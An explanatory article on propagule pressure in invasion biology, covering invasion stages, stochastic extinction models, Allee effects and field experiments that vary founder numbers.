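# Propagule pressure and the establishment of introduced species

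## What propagule pressure means and where the idea came from

Propagule pressure is the total number of individuals of a species that people release, on purpose or by accident, across all releases in a place where the species did not live before. A propagule is any unit able to start a population, such as a seed, a mated female or a group of animals released together. The term belongs to invasion biology, the study of species that humans have carried beyond their native range. Most such introductions fail. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* (2013) puts the success rate at about 10% for invasive weeds. The rate reaches only 30% in conservation programmes and biological control (the release of one species to suppress another), even though people choose those sites carefully.

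Biologists have long tried to explain why some introduced species succeed and others fail, and many now think the number of founders predicts the outcome better than any trait of the species. Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions*, call propagule pressure the "most important determinant of establishment success". This claim covers only establishment, which is one stage of an invasion and one of several outcomes that could count as success.

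### The stages of an invasion

For years zoologists and botanists described invasions differently. Most animal ecologists followed a scheme that the ecologist Mark Williamson set out in the 1990s, in which a species passes through stages on its way from native to invader. Most plant ecologists preferred a scheme that David Richardson and colleagues published in 2000, which consists of a series of barriers. Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues (2011), in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, merged the two into a sequence of four stages, each with its own barriers:

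- **Transport** takes individuals across the geographical barrier that confined the species to its native range.
- **Introduction** takes them out of captivity or cultivation and into the wild. Many species bypass this barrier, among them the marine animals that ships discharge with their ballast water.
- **Establishment** requires individuals to survive and reproduce until the population sustains itself. Botanists usually call this naturalization.
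- **Spread** requires descendants to disperse, and then to survive and breed in surroundings that tend to differ more from the point of release the further they travel.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the world's biodiversity, gives the same stages and barriers in its glossary entry *invasion stages*. Some accounts add a fifth stage, impact, which is the harm or change that an invader causes. Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave it out because impact can occur before the other four stages are complete. They give the example of a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia, since one animal can affect native wildlife without founding a population. Conversely, some species that establish and spread widely seem to do little damage, though in most such cases nobody may have looked hard enough.

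A species can be at different stages in different places. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, is a common cage bird in Britain, where escaped birds soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying group survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida the birds multiplied and spread quite widely before their numbers fell for unknown reasons. The Tresco birds show that breeding alone is not establishment. A population can also breed every year and still shrink in the long run, so definitions of establishment usually require it to persist for several generations.

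The main claim about propagule pressure concerns establishment. Blackburn and colleagues divide the influences on this stage into features of the species (such as its reproductive rate), the location (such as the enemies there) and the particular introduction (above all the number of founders). The older botanical scheme had no obvious place for founder number, which is neither an environmental nor a reproductive barrier. That scheme dealt with whether an individual plant could survive and set seed, while the zoologists' scheme dealt with whether a small population could last.

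Because the claim is about establishment, a fair test has to compare released populations that established with those that died out. Comparing established aliens with species that nobody ever moved would confuse the causes of establishment with the reasons people transport some species and not others.

Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (2024) classifies the propagule pressure hypothesis under successful introduction, meaning survival after arrival, as well as under establishment and spread. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* (2021), a modelling study of plant communities, calls propagule pressure "the leading driver of invasion success", which could include spread. Evidence about establishment does not necessarily support that broader claim.

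### Size, number and total

Two quantities make up propagule pressure, as Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, set out. Propagule size is the number of individuals in one release. Propagule number is the number of separate releases. If people make *k* releases of a species, and these contain *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ individuals, then

propagule pressure = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ.

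Some authors call this sum introduction effort. Two species can reach the same sum by very different routes, as in this invented example:

| | Propagule number (releases) | Propagule size (individuals per release) | Propagule pressure (total individuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Species B | 12 | 10 | 120 |

Species A and Species B look the same in a historical record that gives only the total, though their chances of establishing may differ a good deal. A drought just after the release could kill every individual of Species A, while Species B would have eleven other releases that might succeed. But each of Species B's groups of ten is small enough to die out through bad luck alone.

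A species can establish where an earlier introduction failed, but adding propagule pressure through further releases does not help if conditions rule the species out. Blackburn and colleagues cite the starlings of New York, which established after an earlier introduction at the same location had failed. They also describe a weevil, *Sibinia fastigiata*, that biologists repeatedly released in Australia to control an invasive shrub. It never established, perhaps because the shrub flowers at a different time there than in its native range.

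The IPBES glossary defines colonization pressure as the number of species introduced to a single location, including those that later fail. Suppose one ship releases 120 crabs of a single species into a harbour, and another releases ten individuals from each of twelve species. Both release 120 animals, but the first delivers a colonization pressure of one and a propagule pressure of 120 for its only species, while the second delivers a colonization pressure of twelve and a propagule pressure of ten for each species. Colonization pressure affects how many alien species establish in the harbour, while propagule pressure affects whether a particular species does.

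In practice, propagule pressure and colonization pressure tend to rise together, though not in fixed proportion, because a busier shipping route brings more individuals and more species. This makes it hard to tell which of them matters. *Relationship between propagule pressure and colonization pressure in invasion ecology* (2012) reports on 333 samples of ballast water and sediment collected to examine the link directly, partly because ships may carry whole communities of organisms.

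Authors use different terms. Ricciardi and colleagues use "propagule abundance" for the number of individuals, because plant ecologists already use "propagule size" for the physical dimensions of a seed. They use "propagule frequency" for the number or rate of releases and "propagule richness" for the number of species or genotypes, and they treat all of these as forms of propagule pressure. Two papers can therefore both report an effect of propagule pressure after counting different things.

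### How the idea developed

Charles Elton, whose 1958 book on invasions researchers treat as a founding text, recognised that the dispersal of propagules shapes where plants and animals live, but he did not develop this idea into a measurable concept. In the 1980s, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international body, posed three questions about invasions: which species invade, which habitats they invade, and how people can manage the result. None of them concerned the number of organisms that arrived, yet according to *Plant invasions*, a review of the field, they still underpin most research.

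In his book *Biological Invasions* (1996), Williamson defined propagule pressure as the number of propagules arriving at a site, and he believed that it accounted for much of the variation between regions. He thought that ecologists who wanted to know whether some places are more invasible (intrinsically easier to invade) should first work out how invasion success rises with propagule pressure, and then look at the residuals, the differences between places that this relationship leaves unexplained.

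Lonsdale (1999), in *Global patterns of plant invasions and the concept of invasibility*, turned this advice into an equation:

*E* = *I* × *S*

Here *E* is the number of exotic (non-native) species in a region, *I* the number of species introduced there, and *S* the proportion that survive. Lonsdale broke *S* down into the rates at which species survive competition with native plants, herbivores and disease, chance events such as droughts, and a poor match with the new climate or habitat. Suppose one region has received 100 species and another 50, and ten exotic species now grow in each. The survival rate is 10% in the first and 20% in the second, so the second is easier to invade even though both have the same number of exotic species.

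Lonsdale then compiled plant records from 184 sites around the world. The number of native species at a site, whether it was an island, and whether it was a nature reserve together accounted for nearly 70% of the variation in exotic species. Islands had 2.6 times as many exotics as mainland sites with similar native floras, but he declined to conclude that islands are easier to invade, because nobody knew how many species people had brought to them. Reserves with more visitors also had more exotic plants. Tourists may have carried in seeds, or they may have disturbed the vegetation and so helped exotics already there.

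Lonsdale's equation does not imply that arrivals matter more than survival. Of 466 pasture species introduced into the savannas of northern Australia, about 13% became weeds, compared with a general expectation of around 0.1% for a random assortment of introduced species. The importers had chosen vigorous, hardy plants that suited the climate. Lonsdale attributes the difference to the nature of the species, but pasture seed presumably arrives in large quantities, so founder numbers may explain some of it.

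Lonsdale cites Williamson's definition of propagule pressure, but Lonsdale's own *I* is a number of species, which was later called colonization pressure. His results concern how many exotic species a region has, not what happens to any one of them.

Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2005), in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasions*, shifted attention to individual populations. They proposed that propagule pressure, a composite of propagule size and propagule number, is a key to why some introduced populations establish and others fail. They also argued that it could connect separate lines of research within the field. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009), in *The more you introduce the more you get*, found that the term had acquired at least three distinct definitions. They adopted "colonization pressure" for the number of species so that "propagule pressure" could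 refer only to individuals.

Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, reviewed the evidence and widened the idea again. He included the pattern of releases in time and space as well as their size and number, and he connected propagule pressure with both establishment and spread. He also noted that most studies of invasion success had concentrated on species' traits, so founder number had received less attention.

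### What "strongest predictor" can mean

Authors who rank propagule pressure first do not always say what measure they are using. They may mean that it has the largest effect, so that a given change in founder number shifts the probability of establishment more than a comparable change in anything else. But founders and eggs per clutch have no common unit, so it is unclear whether a tenfold increase in founders should be compared with a doubling of clutch size or with some other change. Researchers can express each predictor relative to how much it varies in their data, but then the ranking depends on the data. It also depends on which other predictors the analysis includes. Cassey and colleagues found weaker effects of propagule pressure in studies that analysed other predictors alongside it.

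Another meaning is consistency, or how regularly studies find an effect in the same direction. Colautti (2006) proposed propagule pressure as a null model (a baseline explanation to rule out before invoking others) and found that it was a significant predictor in 55 of 64 cases. However, only about 29% of the studies in that review had considered it, so the count covers a minority of them. A consistent predictor can also have a small effect. For example, one factor might raise the chance of establishment from 20% to 25% in every study, while a trait raises it from 20% to 80% in half of the studies and has no effect in the rest. The factor is the more consistent predictor, but the trait has a much larger average effect.

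"Strongest" may also refer to variance explained, the share of variation in outcomes that is associated with variation in the predictor. This share depends heavily on how widely the predictor varies in the data. If every release involved between 50 and 60 animals, founder number could explain almost none of the variation in success, even if increasing it from two animals to 500 would greatly improve the chance of success.

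Lonsdale estimates that propagule pressure is implicated in up to 56% of the variation in exotic plant richness. He added the shares associated with island status (13%) and reserve status (9%) to the share his model left unexplained (34%). He describes the total as an upper estimate because the unexplained share includes chance and measurement error, and because islands and reserves differ from other sites in many ways besides arrivals. He also cites an experiment by the ecologist David Tilman in which the number of species sown accounted for 70% of the variance in the number of species that plots gained, though in a single habitat type and over only four years. Both figures concern counts of species, so neither measures how well the number of founders explains whether a given species establishes.

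## Why small founding populations die out

A small group can die out even where its species could thrive. Blackburn, Lockwood and Cassey (2015), in *The influence of numbers on invasion success*, list four kinds of process that threaten small introduced populations: demographic, environmental, genetic and Allee. Extra founders offer some protection against all four, but how much they help, and over what range of founder numbers, depends on the process.

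### Chance births and deaths

Demographic stochasticity is chance variation in individual births and deaths. It would exist even if every individual were identical and conditions never changed, because an animal with a given chance of dying this week either dies or survives. Melbourne's *Demographic stochasticity* illustrates this using 1,000 simulated populations with the same birth and death rates. They should have grown exponentially on average, but 62 died out within 60 time units.

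The simplest model assumes that each individual gives birth at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*, however many others are present. Let *q* be the probability that one founder's line (the founder and all its descendants) eventually dies out. The founder may die before it breeds, which has probability *d*/(*b* + *d*) and ends the line. Otherwise it gives birth, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*), and there are now two individuals. Each starts a line that dies out with probability *q*, and since the lines do not affect each other, both die out with probability *q*². Therefore

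*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

Multiplying by *b* + *d* and rearranging gives

(*q* − 1)(*bq* − *d*) = 0

so *q* is either 1 or *d*/*b*. The chance that the line has already died out is zero at the start, rises with time and levels off at whichever solution it meets first. If *b* is greater than *d*, that is *d*/*b*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, it is 1, and extinction is certain.

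A group of *N* founders fails only if all *N* lines die out, which has probability (*d*/*b*)ᴺ. Hence

probability of establishment = 1 − (*d*/*b*)ᴺ.

Geritz (2011), in *Stochastic Population Models*, derives the same formula by tracking the size of the whole population one birth or death at a time. The table shows what the formula implies.

| Death rate ÷ birth rate | 1 founder | 10 founders | 50 founders | Founders needed for a 95% chance |
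|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

Each additional founder raises the chance of establishment by less than the one before. In the second row, the first founder adds ten percentage points, the eleventh adds about 3.5 and the fifty-first adds about 0.05. The chance varies as much between rows as between columns, and the rows differ in the balance of births and deaths, which depends on the species and the place. In this model, species' traits help determine how many founders are enough, so founder number and traits are compatible explanations.

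Mathematicians call this kind of model a branching process, and they first used it to study the extinction of surnames. Victorians worried that comfortable living was causing aristocratic families to die out. Francis Galton suspected that chance births and deaths could explain this, and he and the mathematician Henry Watson published a solution in 1874, though according to Melbourne nobody solved the problem correctly until 1930. A year later Alfred Lotka applied the corrected solution to American census data and found that a man's male line had a probability of 0.88 of dying out. If ten men each faced that risk independently, the chance that at least one line survived would be about 72%.

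Food and space limit every real population to a maximum size, the carrying capacity, and bad luck will eventually eliminate it. The formula instead treats a population that escapes early extinction as permanently safe. In *Allee effects, propagule pressure and the probability of establishment*, Drake and Lodge therefore measure the probability that a population reaches some large size before it dies out. This is closer to what biologists mean by establishment, and it gives almost the same answer as the formula when births are well above deaths.

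Demographic stochasticity matters less as populations grow. Melbourne shows that the variance it adds to the per-capita growth rate is inversely proportional to population size, so it adds ten times less in a population of 500 than in one of 50. Field studies suggest that environmental variation often becomes the larger influence at around 100 individuals, although this figure ranges over several orders of magnitude. The simple formula leaves out differences between individuals in age, size or genes, which can also add to the variance.

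### Allee effects

The model also assumes that an individual does equally well in a group of two and a group of two hundred, but individuals often survive or reproduce less well when a population is small or sparse. This is called an Allee effect, after Warder C. Allee, who drew attention to the pattern in the mid-twentieth century. Stephens and Sutherland note that ecologists long thought it intriguing but fairly unimportant, and suggest that it may underlie animal sociality, since animals that do better in company have a reason to stay together.

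Finding a mate is the most obvious cause. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all *N* are male is 0.5ᴺ, and the chance that all are female is the same. The chance that the whole group is of one sex is therefore

2 × 0.5ᴺ

which is 50% for two founders, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. This risk can doom a very small group, but it cannot explain why a group of fifty fails. It also disappears if a single founder can breed alone, as a mated female, a self-fertilising plant or an asexual insect can. (Melbourne counts chance sex ratios as demographic stochasticity. They also lower average reproduction in small groups, so they fit both headings.)

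Even when a group includes both sexes, its members may be too thinly spread to find mates. Shaw and Kokko (2015) point out that low densities are typical at the edge of a species' range, so difficulty finding mates can slow an invasion or even prevent it. Drake and Lodge model this by assuming that a population of *n* individuals achieves only a fraction *n*/(*h* + *n*) of its potential births, with *h* set at 20 for what they describe as a moderate effect. At that setting, a population of 20 loses half of its potential births and a population of 180 still loses a tenth, so the effect persists in populations large enough that a single-sex group is extremely unlikely.

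Small groups can also lose a larger share of their members to predators. If predators near a release site eat five animals each season regardless of group size, a group of ten loses half its members, while a group of a hundred loses a twentieth. Animals in larger groups may also spot danger sooner or drive attackers away.

Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. When a population descends from a few founders, relatives soon have to mate, and their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* models an unusual case, a population of the bee *L. leucozonium* founded by one female that had mated once. A fertilised egg of this species normally becomes a female, but one that inherits two identical copies of the sex-determining gene becomes a male that is effectively sterile. A small founding group has few versions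 of the gene, so many of its fertilised eggs become sterile males. Extinction and survival were both likely in the simulations, but populations that lasted two generations then had a negligible risk of extinction, at least where the habitat could hold 1,000 bees. Inbreeding may take effect more slowly in other species. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* suggests a genetic Allee effect as a possible reason for delayed extinctions.

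How much an Allee effect threatens a small population depends on whether the effect is weak or strong. *Pushed beyond the brink* distinguishes the two by whether individuals replace themselves at very low densities. Under a weak Allee effect they still do, on average, so a small population grows, but more slowly than a larger one. Under a strong Allee effect, a population tends to shrink if it is below a critical density and grow if it is above it. For example, the model in *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect* (2013) uses a critical population size of 50 individuals.

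Chance can carry a population across the threshold in either direction. In a small example from Geritz, one individual has a birth rate of about 0.6 and a death rate of 1, while three together have a birth rate of about 3.1 and a death rate of 3. The threshold lies between two and three individuals, but a pair can still grow through a lucky run of births, and a group of four can still die out. *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population under a strong Allee effect* (2015) studies a population below its threshold that a steady flow of immigrants keeps alive until it crosses by chance.

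An invented case shows how a strong Allee effect changes the value of extra founders. In one species deaths always occur at 0.8 times the rate of births. In another the same is true of groups of ten or more, but in smaller groups deaths occur at 1.25 times the rate of births. Applying Geritz's method to both gives these chances of establishment:

| Founders | No Allee effect | Strong Allee effect, threshold at ten |
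|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

Without the Allee effect, the first founder raises the chance of establishment the most, and each later one raises it less. With the Allee effect, the first founder adds under two percentage points and the tenth adds about twelve, after which the gains shrink again. The chance of establishment therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the number of founders grows, and releasing ten animals instead of five raises it much more than releasing five instead of one.

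Drake and Lodge found a similar pattern when they modelled invasions with and without mate limitation. Without an Allee effect, the chance of invasion rose quickly even among the smallest groups. With one, it stayed low for small groups and could change steeply near the critical size. Their curves are better evidence of how the chance of invasion varies with group size than of the actual probabilities. The values they report give a critical size of about 135, but they count 100 individuals as an invasion, so a population could meet their definition and still be more likely to shrink than to grow.

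### Bad years and catastrophes

Environmental stochasticity is variation in conditions, such as a run of cold springs, that affects all members of a population together. In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) distinguishes these small or moderate disturbances from catastrophes, which cut a population suddenly and severely. Both can destroy large groups, because a frost that kills 90% of the animals does so whether there are 20 or 2,000.

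The formula for independent founders fails here because it multiplies the founders' separate risks together, which is valid only if one founder's death is unrelated to the others' chances. Suppose half of all years are good, and a line founded in a good year dies out with probability 0.8, while in a bad year every line dies out. A single founder then has a 10% chance of success, as in the earlier example where *d*/*b* was 0.9. But ten founders released together have a 45% chance instead of the 65% the formula gives, and fifty have a 50% chance instead of over 99%. Once the group is large enough to succeed in any good year, adding more animals to the same release does not help, although spreading them over several years might.

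Fluctuations can also turn apparent growth into decline. Imagine a population that multiplies by 1.6 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, with the two equally common. The average multiplier is 1.05, which looks like growth. Yet one good year followed by one bad year leaves 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the original population, so it shrinks by a fifth every two years. Lande expresses this through the long-run growth rate. If the growth rate has mean *r* and environmental variance *V*, the long-run rate is

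*r* − *V*/2.

If a population's yearly growth rate has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2, its long-run growth rate is the mean minus half the variance, or −0.05. The population is therefore heading for extinction even though its average growth is positive.

Catastrophes also lower the long-run growth rate, by their frequency multiplied by their size on a logarithmic scale. One that leaves 13.5% of a population alive has a size of 2 on this scale. A population that otherwise grows at 0.1 a year can therefore withstand such events only if they happen less often than once every 20 years on average.

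When the long-run growth rate is negative, extra founders only delay extinction slightly, because the time to extinction rises with the logarithm of the starting number. At a long-run rate of −0.1 a year, ten founders would last about 23 years and a thousand about 69. Anyone who checked after 30 years might record the larger introduction as established and credit its size, even though both populations were certain to die out.

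When the long-run rate is positive, numbers do help against environmental stochasticity, but more slowly than they help against chance births and deaths. Lande himself calculated how long populations persist once they have reached carrying capacity, which is a different question from whether a few founders get that far. His equations for growth below the ceiling nevertheless imply an answer. If environmental stochasticity is the only threat, and extinction means falling to one individual, *N* founders fail with a probability of about

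*N*⁻ᶜ, where *c* = 2*r*/*V* − 1.

If the mean and variance are both 0.1, *c* is 1, so ten founders fail 10% of the time and a hundred fail 1% of the time. If the variance rises to 0.16, *c* falls to 0.25, so ten founders fail 56% of the time and a hundred fail 32%. With only demographic stochasticity and *d*/*b* at 0.9, a hundred founders would fail about three times in 100,000.

Before Lande, several authors had ranked catastrophes as the greatest danger to populations, followed by environmental stochasticity and then demographic stochasticity. Lande showed that theory supports only part of this ranking. Demographic stochasticity is the least important of the three in sufficiently large populations, but which of the other two matters more depends on how much population growth varies and how frequent and severe catastrophes are. He also argued that earlier work had been too pessimistic, since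 a population of modest size can survive both environmental stochasticity and catastrophes for a long time if its long-run growth rate is well above zero. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) caution that such general results rest on a simple treatment of catastrophes, which modellers usually represent either as extreme swings in birth and death rates or as random events that remove a large share of the population.

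Later theory showed that bad years and Allee effects can reinforce each other. According to *Pushed beyond the brink*, environmental stochasticity can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. Suppose the population that multiplies by 1.6 or 0.5 does so only while it is small, and multiplies by 1.9 or 0.6 when it is larger and mates are easier to find. Under constant, average conditions, it would grow at either size. If good and bad years alternate, it shrinks by 20% every two years while small but grows by 14% when larger. Measuring average growth would miss this threshold size, below which the population declines.

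*Pace and parity predict the short-term persistence of small plant populations* compares the effects of demographic and environmental stochasticity in modelled plants. Increasing the founding population size by one standard deviation reduced the odds of extinction by 78% under demographic stochasticity and by 68% under environmental stochasticity, a difference in the direction that theory predicts. Under both together, the reduction was 90%. So larger founding populations do not necessarily matter less when populations face several risks at once, even though they give less protection against environmental stochasticity.

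### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism leaves a different pattern in the relation between founder number and failure, and most of them should leave other traces as well.

| Mechanism | How the chance of failure changes as founders increase | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic stochasticity | Falls by the same proportion with each extra founder | Failures mostly come early, and neighbouring releases fail independently |
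| Strong Allee effect | Falls little at first, steeply near the threshold, then little again | Small groups shrink on average even in good conditions |
| Environmental stochasticity | Falls by roughly the same proportion with each doubling of founders | Releases at one place do badly in the same years |
| Catastrophes | Falls to a floor and stays there | Large groups vanish suddenly |
| Inbreeding | Depends on how closely related the founders are as well as on their number | Decline sets in after some generations, and unrelated newcomers reverse it |

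A weak Allee effect is the hardest to detect this way because it may only make the early part of the curve slightly less steep. Several mechanisms can also operate at once.

Pooling different species can also obscure why introductions fail. Suppose half of the species in a historical record can never survive in their new home, while each founder of the other half fails with probability 0.8. Introductions of ten founders then succeed 45% of the time, and introductions of fifty succeed 50% of the time. A single species that faces good and bad years can produce the same figures, so a curve fitted to the record cannot show which explanation is right. Repeated releases of one species could distinguish them, since an unsuitable species fails every year while a suitable one fails only in the bad years. The most direct test for a strong Allee effect is to measure whether individuals in small groups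 replace themselves.

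## Experiments that vary the number of founders

People who introduce animals or plants rarely choose the number at random. They may send more insects to sites with healthy host plants, or release more of a species that did well elsewhere. Large releases will then succeed more often even if the number released has no effect. Suppose a population establishes at 60% of good sites and 20% of poor ones, however many animals it starts with. If managers release 200 animals at each good site and 20 at each poor one, the large releases will succeed three times as often as the small ones.

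Assigning release sizes at random removes any link between release size and site quality, because good and poor sites are equally likely to receive 20 animals or 200. Over many sites, the two sizes will then succeed about equally often unless the number of founders itself matters. Random assignment also balances differences between sites that nobody thought to measure, but only on average. If each release size has just five sites, one size may still get the better sites by luck.

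Experimenters also know how many animals they released. Yeates, Schooler and colleagues (2012) note in *Biological control as an invasion process* that researchers often cannot determine when or where an introduction happened, or how many organisms it involved. Biologists plan introductions for biological control, so they can vary the number of organisms released and revisit the sites.

### Insects released in the field

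Three experiments used insects that authorities were introducing to control weeds. Grevstad (1999), in *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*, released two species of leaf beetle into stands of purple loosestrife across central New York State. In New Zealand, Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect that feeds on broom, along a line 135 km long. Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, also worked in New Zealand, using a leaf beetle that eats the forest weed *Tradescantia*.

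| Experiment | Founders per release | Sites or releases | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grevstad, loosestrife beetles | 20, 60, 180 or 540 | 36 sites | 3 years | Larger releases of both species established more often |
| Memmott and colleagues, broom psyllid | 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 or 270 | 55 releases: five of 270 and ten of each other size | 6 years | Larger releases established more often; psyllids remained at 22 sites |
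| Williams and colleagues, *Tradescantia* beetle | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 | 30 sites, five for each size | 19 weeks | 19 populations produced pupae; all 11 failures began with 16 beetles or fewer |

In the psyllid experiment, Memmott and colleagues found that the size of the release mattered only during the first year, as one would expect if the surviving populations soon grew large enough to escape the risks of being small. Later losses had other causes. According to Williams and colleagues, about 30% of the psyllid populations died out within five years because their sites were destroyed, which could account for around half of the 33 populations missing at the end.

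Williams and colleagues controlled conditions more tightly than is usual in field experiments. They assigned the six release sizes to sites at random and gave each site about one square metre of potted host plants, which they watered throughout. The sites were at least 500 m apart, and in a separate test only 1% of 1,200 beetles found an empty patch of plants 60 m away, so beetles were unlikely to move between sites. All the beetles were newly emerged and unmated. Groups of 16 or fewer contained equal numbers of each sex, so that none would be single-sex by chance.

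Nine of the 20 releases of 16 beetles or fewer established populations, as did all ten releases of 32 or 64. But a population counted as established if at least one of its offspring reached the pupal stage in the first season, which is a much weaker condition than being self-sustaining. A group of 64 has many more chances than a group of two to produce at least one pupa, even if each beetle does equally well in both.

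If each beetle's line failed with probability 0.91, the formula for independent founders gives an expected nine successes among the 20 smaller releases and between nine and ten among the ten larger ones. These are almost exactly the experiment's totals. The 0.91 was chosen to fit the smaller releases, so the match does not prove that the founders were independent, but an Allee effect is not needed to explain the success counts.

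### Whether individuals do worse in small groups

Growth rates offer a better test for Allee effects, because demographic stochasticity makes small groups less predictable without lowering the average number of offspring per founder. Field experiments have given mixed results. Grevstad found that populations grew faster from larger releases, while the psyllid experiment gave no evidence of an Allee effect. *French wasps in the New World* (Fauvergue and Hopper 2009) reports an Allee effect in a parasitic wasp, but an earlier release experiment by Fauvergue and colleagues (2007) found none.

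In the *Tradescantia* beetle, growth per founder was low in the smallest groups, rose with release size, and then fell or levelled off in the largest. Williams and colleagues cautiously take this as support for an Allee effect and suggest two possible causes, neither of which the experiment measured. Small groups may have produced too few larvae to satiate the local spiders and mites, or adults may have struggled to find mates.

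The evidence for this pattern is thin. The curve explained only 17% of the variation in growth and fitted slightly better than a straight line after adjusting for its extra complexity. Growth was measured as the logarithm of the number of pupae divided by the number of founders, which is undefined when there are no pupae, so the researchers added 0.001 to each data point. This places extinct populations far below any survivor. Seven of the 26 populations analysed were extinct, all from releases of 16 or fewer. Some of the apparent slow growth of small groups therefore reflects extinctions, which chance births and deaths could cause without any Allee effect. However, the analysis left out four small releases whose adults vanished early, so it may have missed some of the harm that predators did to small groups.

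Argentine ants show the opposite pattern. In *Role of propagule size in the success of incipient colonies* (2000), colonies started with between 10 and 1,000 workers. Those with more workers raised more brood, but their growth per head was lower. The number of queens did not affect brood production, although only queens can start new lineages. Counting founders is therefore less simple for ants than for beetles, because ten workers without a queen are not a propagule, and a queen needs workers to establish successfully.

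### Habitat and resident species

The effect of founder number is easiest to detect when everything else is constant, but an experiment that standardises habitat can't show much about how that effect compares with the effect of habitat. Even with identical potted plants, population growth in the *Tradescantia* beetle varied widely between sites that had received the same number of founders. Williams and colleagues add that population size also explained little of the variation in growth in the loosestrife experiment, and that environmental variation seemed to have a major influence on which populations established. Yeates and colleagues, who also studied insects released against loosestrife, found effects of both disturbance and propagule pressure.

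Later releases of the *Tradescantia* beetle suggest that establishment also depends on the release site. New Zealand's control programme released about 200 adults at a time, well above the minimum of 100 that Williams and colleagues recommend. The beetle has established at several sites, particularly warmer ones on the North Island, and cooler conditions may have lowered its chances further south. Larger releases might compensate for slow breeding in the cold, but only where the population can still grow.

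Resident species can resist newcomers by eating them, competing with them or infecting them. Hollebone and Hay (2007) and Britton and Gozlan (2013) found that enough propagule pressure can overcome this resistance, while Barney and colleagues (2016) found that resistance can hold even when propagule pressure is high.

These results are compatible if the effect of extra founders depends on how many there already are and on how the resident species resist them. For example, if native predators in a pond can eat 20 newly arrived fish before the rest grow too large to catch, a release of ten will fail but a release of a hundred will leave 80 survivors. If a native disease in a second pond kills 99% of the arrivals, a release of a hundred will leave one survivor on average. If native fish in a third pond take all the food that the newcomers need to breed, no realistic release will succeed. An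 experiment that compares ten fish with a hundred would find a large effect of founder number in the first pond and little or none in the other two.

Resistance to invasion may also depend on how well a community is connected to others. In *Propagule pressure and native community connectivity interact to influence invasion success*, King and Howeth (2019) varied the propagule pressure of the water flea *Daphnia lumholtzi* and the connections between communities of native zooplankton. The effect of adding founders depended on how well connected the native communities were.

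### Genetic background and mating history

A larger group of founders usually contains more genetic variety, so an experiment that varies only the number of animals released cannot show whether numbers or variety helped. Biologists can separate the two effects by choosing where the founders come from. In one field experiment, they moved mated female water striders, insects that live on the surface of the water, into 90 streams where the species was absent. They varied the number of females from two to 16 and took them from either one source population or two. More females and a second source population each raised the chance of colonisation. The source populations differed genetically, so the benefit of a second source probably came from genetic variety.

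With laboratory animals, researchers can vary genetic diversity while keeping the number of founders the same. In *The roles of demography and genetics in the early stages of colonization*, Szűcs, Melbourne and colleagues (2014) did this by founding populations of flour beetles from three genetic backgrounds that ranged from inbred to outbred. Hedge and colleagues (2013) made a similar comparison in oysters. Among their larger groups, 76% of the genetically diverse ones colonised successfully, compared with about 37% of the less diverse ones. The smaller, less dense groups did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect this is because interactions between larvae in the water column depend on how many larvae there are. In their model of colonisation, diversity and founder number generally reinforced each other when there were positive feedbacks, such as animals gathering together, but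 greater diversity reduced colonisation by groups of fewer than four.

The oyster result makes it hard to rank group size and genetic diversity by importance. Genetically diverse groups had about twice the success rate of genetically poor ones when groups were larger, but not when they were smaller. Testing only one group size would have given a misleading picture of how much genetic diversity matters.

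The genotypes of the founders can matter as well as their number. The title of one *Daphnia* study gives its main finding: *Benefits of increased colonist quantity and genetic diversity for colonization depend on colonist identity*. The researchers measured how soon each of nine genotypes reproduced, how many young it released and how well it survived. A larger or more varied group may do well because it is more likely to include one vigorous genotype, but a smaller group of the right animals could do equally well.

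The number of animals released can understate the number of parents, because a female who has mated with several males carries sperm from males that were not released. She is also less likely to depend entirely on an infertile mate. *Polyandry provides reproductive and genetic benefits in colonising populations* compares flour beetle populations whose founding females had mated with one male or with several. The researchers kept the populations at high temperature and followed them for ten generations or until they died out. Six of the 53 populations founded by females with one mate died out in the first generation, while none of the 55 founded by females with several mates did. Across all generations, the median population size was 85 for those founded by females with one mate and 162 for those founded by females with several.

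### Tiny releases that succeed

Some populations establish from only one or a few founders. Grevstad released 20 egg-carrying loosestrife beetles, each alone at a separate site, and one founded a population that was still there three generations later. Some of the psyllid releases of two and four animals also succeeded.

These cases rule out an absolute minimum number of founders for the species concerned, but the number of founders could still strongly affect the chance of establishment. If each egg-carrying beetle had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64% with 20 beetles and 95% with 60. With only one success in 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.1% or as high as 25%.

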